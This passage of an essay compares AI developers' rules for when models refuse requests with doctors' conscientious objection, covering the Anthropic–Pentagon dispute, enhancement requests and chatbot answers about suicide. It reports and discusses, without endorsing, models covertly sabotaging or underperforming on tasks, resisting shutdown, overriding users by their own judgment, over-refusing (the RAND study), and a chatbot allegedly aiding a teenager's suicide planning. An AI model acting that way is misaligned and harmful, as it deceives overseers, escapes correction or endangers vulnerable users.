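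Anthropic's nearest parallel to a doctor who refuses to help with an execution is a soldier who refuses to fire on peaceful protesters. People who seize power illegitimately have always needed many others to cooperate, and the company worries that AI systems could do the work instead. It therefore wants Claude to refuse to help with such a seizure even if Anthropic itself asks. This reason for refusing is political and would apply equally to a soldier, a clerk or an engineer.

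Anthropic also tells Claude to act as a "transparent conscientious objector". Claude may keep its reasons to itself, but it should make clear that it isn't helping, and it must not give a deliberately poor answer while implying that it has done its best. The blogger thezvi, in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, thinks this is a good rule for people too. In medical ethics, "conscientious" describes the grounds for a refusal, but Anthropic uses the phrase mainly to mean refusing openly, which a model can do whether or not it has any beliefs to violate.

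OpenAI gives its models less room to judge. Its Model Spec sets out a chain of command, with OpenAI's own rules at the top, then the instructions of developers who build products on its models, then those of users. In the October 2025 version, since replaced, OpenAI (2025) told models to obey developers and users except in specific categories, such as instructions for self-harm or help with a violent act, which call for a refusal or a limited, safer answer. The grounds for refusal are therefore harm, law and rules set higher in the chain. A role's purpose matters mainly when a developer has confined the model to a task, such as teaching math.

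According to OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, benefiting humanity is the company's goal, but it doesn't want its models to pursue that goal autonomously. OpenAI thus deliberately avoids having its models adopt this goal the way a doctor adopts the goals of medicine. This caution is sensible, because a model that pursued humanity's good by its own judgment might override the people it was supposed to help. But a model that hasn't adopted a purpose can't refuse a request on the ground that it would defeat that purpose.

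Microsoft puts even more weight on authority. *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, September 2026) describes a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct that ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Microsoft's models would have to accept being shut down, and they would have to fail at a task rather than work around a rule. A model that stops for this reason is obeying the people who set the rule, even if the user sees it as a refusal. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.

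A doctor can refuse a prison warden's request by appealing to a separate authority, the standards of the medical profession. A model that follows Microsoft's draft or OpenAI's chain of command can refuse a user by appealing to its developer, but it has no comparable authority to appeal to if it objects to the developer's own request. Anthropic does allow Claude to refuse requests from Anthropic, but not to deceive the company, sabotage its work or resist being shut down.

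These documents describe how the companies want their models to behave, and Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not always behave that way. Anthropic wrote its constitution for its general-access models and notes that some of its specialized models do not fully fit it, which matters because governments often use specialized models.

### The Defense Department's demand

In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic worked with its partners to allow uses that suited the agency's mission. Judge Rita Lin, who recounts the episode in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), found no sign that the agency was unhappy with the result. The requester's role made the difference here, since a question about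 a dangerous virus that may be alarming from a stranger may be routine from a public health laboratory.

Lin's order mainly concerned a much larger dispute between Anthropic and the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. The department had been using Claude Gov, Anthropic's models for national security work, since March 2025. Anthropic's terms allowed their use for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. That fall, the department told Anthropic to drop every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

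On February 24, 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. According to an account the government did not dispute, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that none of the department's other suppliers had raised them or would ever hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. Otherwise, he would label the company a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions.

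Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, refused the day before the deadline. He gave a different reason for each limit:

- Fully autonomous weapons choose and attack targets without human involvement. Amodei thought they might eventually prove critical to national defense, but that current AI was too unreliable to run them and would endanger both soldiers and civilians.
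- Mass surveillance within the United States was, in his view, incompatible with democratic values. The government can legally buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can assemble them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. He argued that this is legal only because the law has not caught up.

Miller and Brody would class the objection to autonomous weapons as one about competence. A surgeon who has never performed an operation should decline to perform it, but may accept after enough training. Similarly, Amodei offered to work with the department to make the technology more reliable. The objection to surveillance comes from a view about democracy, so it would remain however well the software worked. Neither objection rests on a view of what an AI model is for, in the way a doctor's refusal can rest on the claim that medicine exists to heal.

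Anthropic appealed to its own purpose as a company, arguing that dropping the limits "would erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". Other AI companies have other founding purposes, so this argument gives them no reason to refuse. Amodei also wrote that Anthropic could not agree "in good conscience", and he promised to help the department move smoothly to another supplier. He sounded like a doctor who will not assist a suicide but will refer the patient. Someone who believed that no company should provide these services would be less willing to help with the transfer, although the department also used Claude for much work that Anthropic did not object to.

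On February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The formal letter that followed was narrower. Amodei (2026) told customers in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that the letter covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of contracts with the department. On March 4, after Hegseth had signed the designation, one of his under secretaries was still negotiating with Amodei and wrote that "we are very close here".

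Anthropic sued in two courts, under different laws, and got opposite results. In California, Judge Lin ruled on August 27 that the government had illegally retaliated against the company for its public criticism, had given it no chance to respond beforehand, and had misused a law aimed at saboteurs. She accepted that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal.

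On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington ruled for the department by two votes to one. Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, quotes Judge Gregory Katsas, who thought the department had reason to fear that Anthropic "might manipulate Claude’s design" so that it would not perform tasks the contract allowed. Lin had found that Anthropic could not see, change or switch off a model after delivering it. Katsas's concern seems to be about what the company might build into a model beforehand, much as a warden might suspect that a reluctant doctor will attend an execution and quietly spoil it. Anthropic's rule that any refusal by Claude should be open addresses this suspicion, but a government that distrusts the company has little reason to believe the rule will be followed.

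On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). It argued that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Morse (2026) expected the court to agree, but the court had not ruled on the request by November 20 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

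Meanwhile, the department has found replacements. OpenAI announced a deal to supply it on the day the department broke with Anthropic. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported in September that the transfer of classified work was nearly complete. Anthropic has not softened its position, and *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude, Still Won’t Say What It Protects* (Goa, 2026) notes that the company's new usage policy, in force since November 12, tightens the rules on weapons software and surveillance.

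### Whether Anthropic was in a doctor's position

In this dispute, as when doctors refuse to help with executions, a state wanted something legal and was refused. But Claude itself did not refuse anything. The two limits were terms in a contract, and Lin found that Anthropic could not technically enforce them or directly see what the department did with its models. Anthropic's position was more like that of the companies that make the drugs for lethal injections. In 2011 the Danish company Lundbeck told its distributors not to supply an anesthetic to prisons that carry out executions, and Pfizer adopted similar controls on several drugs in 2016.

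| | Doctors and executions | Drug companies and executions | Anthropic and the Defense Department |
|---|---|---|---|
| What they withheld | Their skill | Their drugs | Permission for two uses of a model |
| Main reason | Medicine exists to heal | The drugs exist to help patients | AI is too unreliable for one use and threatens democracy in the other |
| Could they prevent the use? | Only their own part in it | Partly, by controlling distributors | Not once they had delivered the model |
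| How the government responded | Found other staff and hid their names | Found other suppliers and methods | Found other suppliers and penalized the company |

Pfizer could argue from purpose by saying that it makes its products to save and improve patients' lives. Anthropic could not easily make a similar argument about Claude, because Claude is a general-purpose model and Anthropic was already supplying it for planning military operations. A company that sells AI only for reading X-rays could make the argument more easily.

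The penalties also set this case apart. When anesthesiologists turned Missouri down, the state did not forbid hospitals to employ them. If a government can punish a supplier for refusing, other suppliers will be reluctant to refuse even when they have good grounds. They face much less pressure if the government just buys elsewhere.

Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief supporting the government, makes the best case for the department. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), he agrees that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but he objects to a supplier selling the military something essential while keeping control over its lawful uses. Voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company, and a commander needs to know that a tool will be available. North Carolina's supreme court reasoned similarly when it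 held that the medical board could not overrule the legislature about executions.

This argument is stronger for weapons than for surveillance. The department has more experience of war than Anthropic, though Anthropic knows more about how its models fail. On surveillance, Amodei complained that legislators had never considered what AI makes possible. If he is right, such surveillance is lawful mostly because nobody has yet decided whether to allow it, so deferring to the law does not amount to deferring to the voters.

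Doctors who refuse can cite a professional association that tells all its members to do the same, but Anthropic had no such body behind it. The closest equivalent was a brief supporting Anthropic that employees of OpenAI and Google filed in their personal capacities. OpenAI took the department's work anyway. Engineers who agree with each other across companies might one day form a profession with its own code, but for now their employers decide which work to accept.

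### Requests to look better or perform better

Developers treat enhancement mostly as a matter of personal choice and safety. Anthropic wants Claude to respect an adult's right to take legal risks with their own life, though Claude may voice concern. A healthy person who asks about a facelift should therefore get an informative answer. This approach is close to the neurology academy's position on drugs for concentration and far from Miller and Brody's, because nobody has to show that the request serves a medical goal.

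In 2023, Yi Xie and colleagues tested ChatGPT as an adviser on cosmetic surgery by asking it nine questions about nose surgery, based on a checklist from the American Society of Plastic Surgeons. It explained the procedure and its risks clearly and coherently, but could not give detailed advice for an individual. The researchers were assessing the quality of the information. A surgeon deciding whether to operate also needs to ask why the patient wants the surgery, because a patient with body dysmorphic disorder could receive accurate answers to all nine questions and still be someone a careful surgeon would turn away.

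A case that doctors at the University of Washington published in 2025 shows how much can depend on whether an AI system asks why a user wants information. A sixty-year-old man wanted to remove chloride from his diet and, after consulting ChatGPT, replaced his table salt with sodium bromide for three months. He developed bromide poisoning, with paranoia and hallucinations, and spent three weeks in the hospital. The doctors never saw his conversation, but when they put a similar question to an older version of ChatGPT, it suggested bromide without a specific health warning and did not ask why they wanted to know, as they presumed a medical professional would. The man was trying to improve an ordinary diet, so his case is closer to enhancement than to treatment. One conversation with an old version does not show whether newer models would ask.

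OpenAI is stricter with users under eighteen. In December 2025 it added principles to its Model Spec that call for extra care with these users on body image and dangerous substances. The neurologists' academy also set its strictest limit for children. Such a rule is harder for an AI company to follow than for a doctor, because the company often has to guess a user's age from what the user types.

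### Requests for help to die

In August 2025, Ryan McBain of the RAND Corporation and colleagues published a study of how chatbots answer questions about suicide. Thirteen clinical experts sorted thirty questions into five levels of risk. A request for national statistics might carry very little risk, while a question whose answer could help someone attempt suicide would carry a great deal. The researchers asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each question 100 times, producing 9,000 answers.

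None of the chatbots directly answered any question at the highest level of risk, and ChatGPT and Claude always answered those at the lowest. Between these extremes, the chatbots were about as likely to answer a high-risk question directly as a low-risk one. Gemini gave direct answers much less often than the other two, which made it safer with dangerous questions but less useful to someone who wanted to understand a friend's depression.

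McBain's team sent chatbots single questions, but people in despair may talk to one for months. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. That October it estimated that 0.15 percent of its weekly users, which would have been more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. In its own test of difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, an updated model behaved as intended 91 percent of the time, up from 77 percent for its predecessor, which still leaves many failures among so many users.

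The parents of Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, sued OpenAI that August, alleging that ChatGPT had helped him plan his death and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI denied responsibility, saying that he had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than a hundred times. A doctor who gave a patient what he needed to carry out such a plan could not defend himself by saying he had also referred the patient for help many times. Miller and Brody's duty of fidelity requires staying with a patient in danger and refusing to contribute to the danger. By the parents' account, the chatbot stayed with Adam but contributed to the danger he was in.

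*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, October 2026) reported that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI over similar complaints on October 14, after Florida did so in June. They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not, and that the chatbot assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence, encouraged delusions and gave dangerous medical advice. OpenAI replied that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on industry-wide policies. The alleged misrepresentation resembles a breach of Miller and Brody's duty not to misrepresent medicine. A company that invites people to confide in its software also takes on some responsibility for how the software responds.

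A rule against helping with suicide is easy to justify when the user is a teenager in crisis, but it fits less well when a dying woman in Oregon asks how to apply for an assisted death. The law permits her request, and the answer consists of eligibility rules and the names of official forms. Explaining these doesn't give her the means to end her life, because two doctors still have to assess her. A general chatbot could therefore tell her what the law allows, ask how she is coping and suggest palliative care, while refusing to discuss drugs or doses with anyone.

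The same answer could harm someone else. A depressed man of thirty might tell a chatbot he is terminally ill, and the chatbot cannot examine him. He might also read truthful information about assisted dying as a suggestion. A hospice that runs its own assistant knows who its patients are and can have a nurse call them. The two settings should be treated differently more because the hospice can find out more about its users than because their purposes differ.

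### Software that decides who may choose suicide

Philip Nitschke, an Australian former doctor who campaigns for access to assisted suicide, designed a capsule in which people can end their lives. In 2021 he told the Swiss broadcaster SWI swissinfo.ch that he hoped to remove psychiatric review from the process. An AI system would instead test whether a person had the mental capacity to decide, and someone who passed could go ahead without a doctor's approval.

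He has a point about doctors' reliability. In a 1997 study by Daniel Marson and colleagues, five physicians judged whether older people were competent to consent to treatment. The physicians agreed in 98 percent of judgments about healthy people but in only 56 percent of those about people with mild Alzheimer's disease. Software could at least apply the same standard to everyone. But a program that was consistently too lenient would make the same irreversible mistake many times. People could also practice for the test or take it while a relative coached them from across the room.

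A test of capacity also leaves out most of what Miller and Brody want a doctor to consider. The man with HIV in the Dutch documentary might well have passed such a test, but his doctor had to know the illness and what treatment might still do to judge that it was too soon for him to die. Nitschke would call this paternalism, since he regards choosing when to die as a right that needs no medical approval. On his view, the software should not assess whether death is a reasonable last resort.

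Barker and colleagues also want to stop doctors from handling the lethal drug, but they would still have doctors assess capacity, whereas Nitschke's plan would not require anyone to meet the person before their death.
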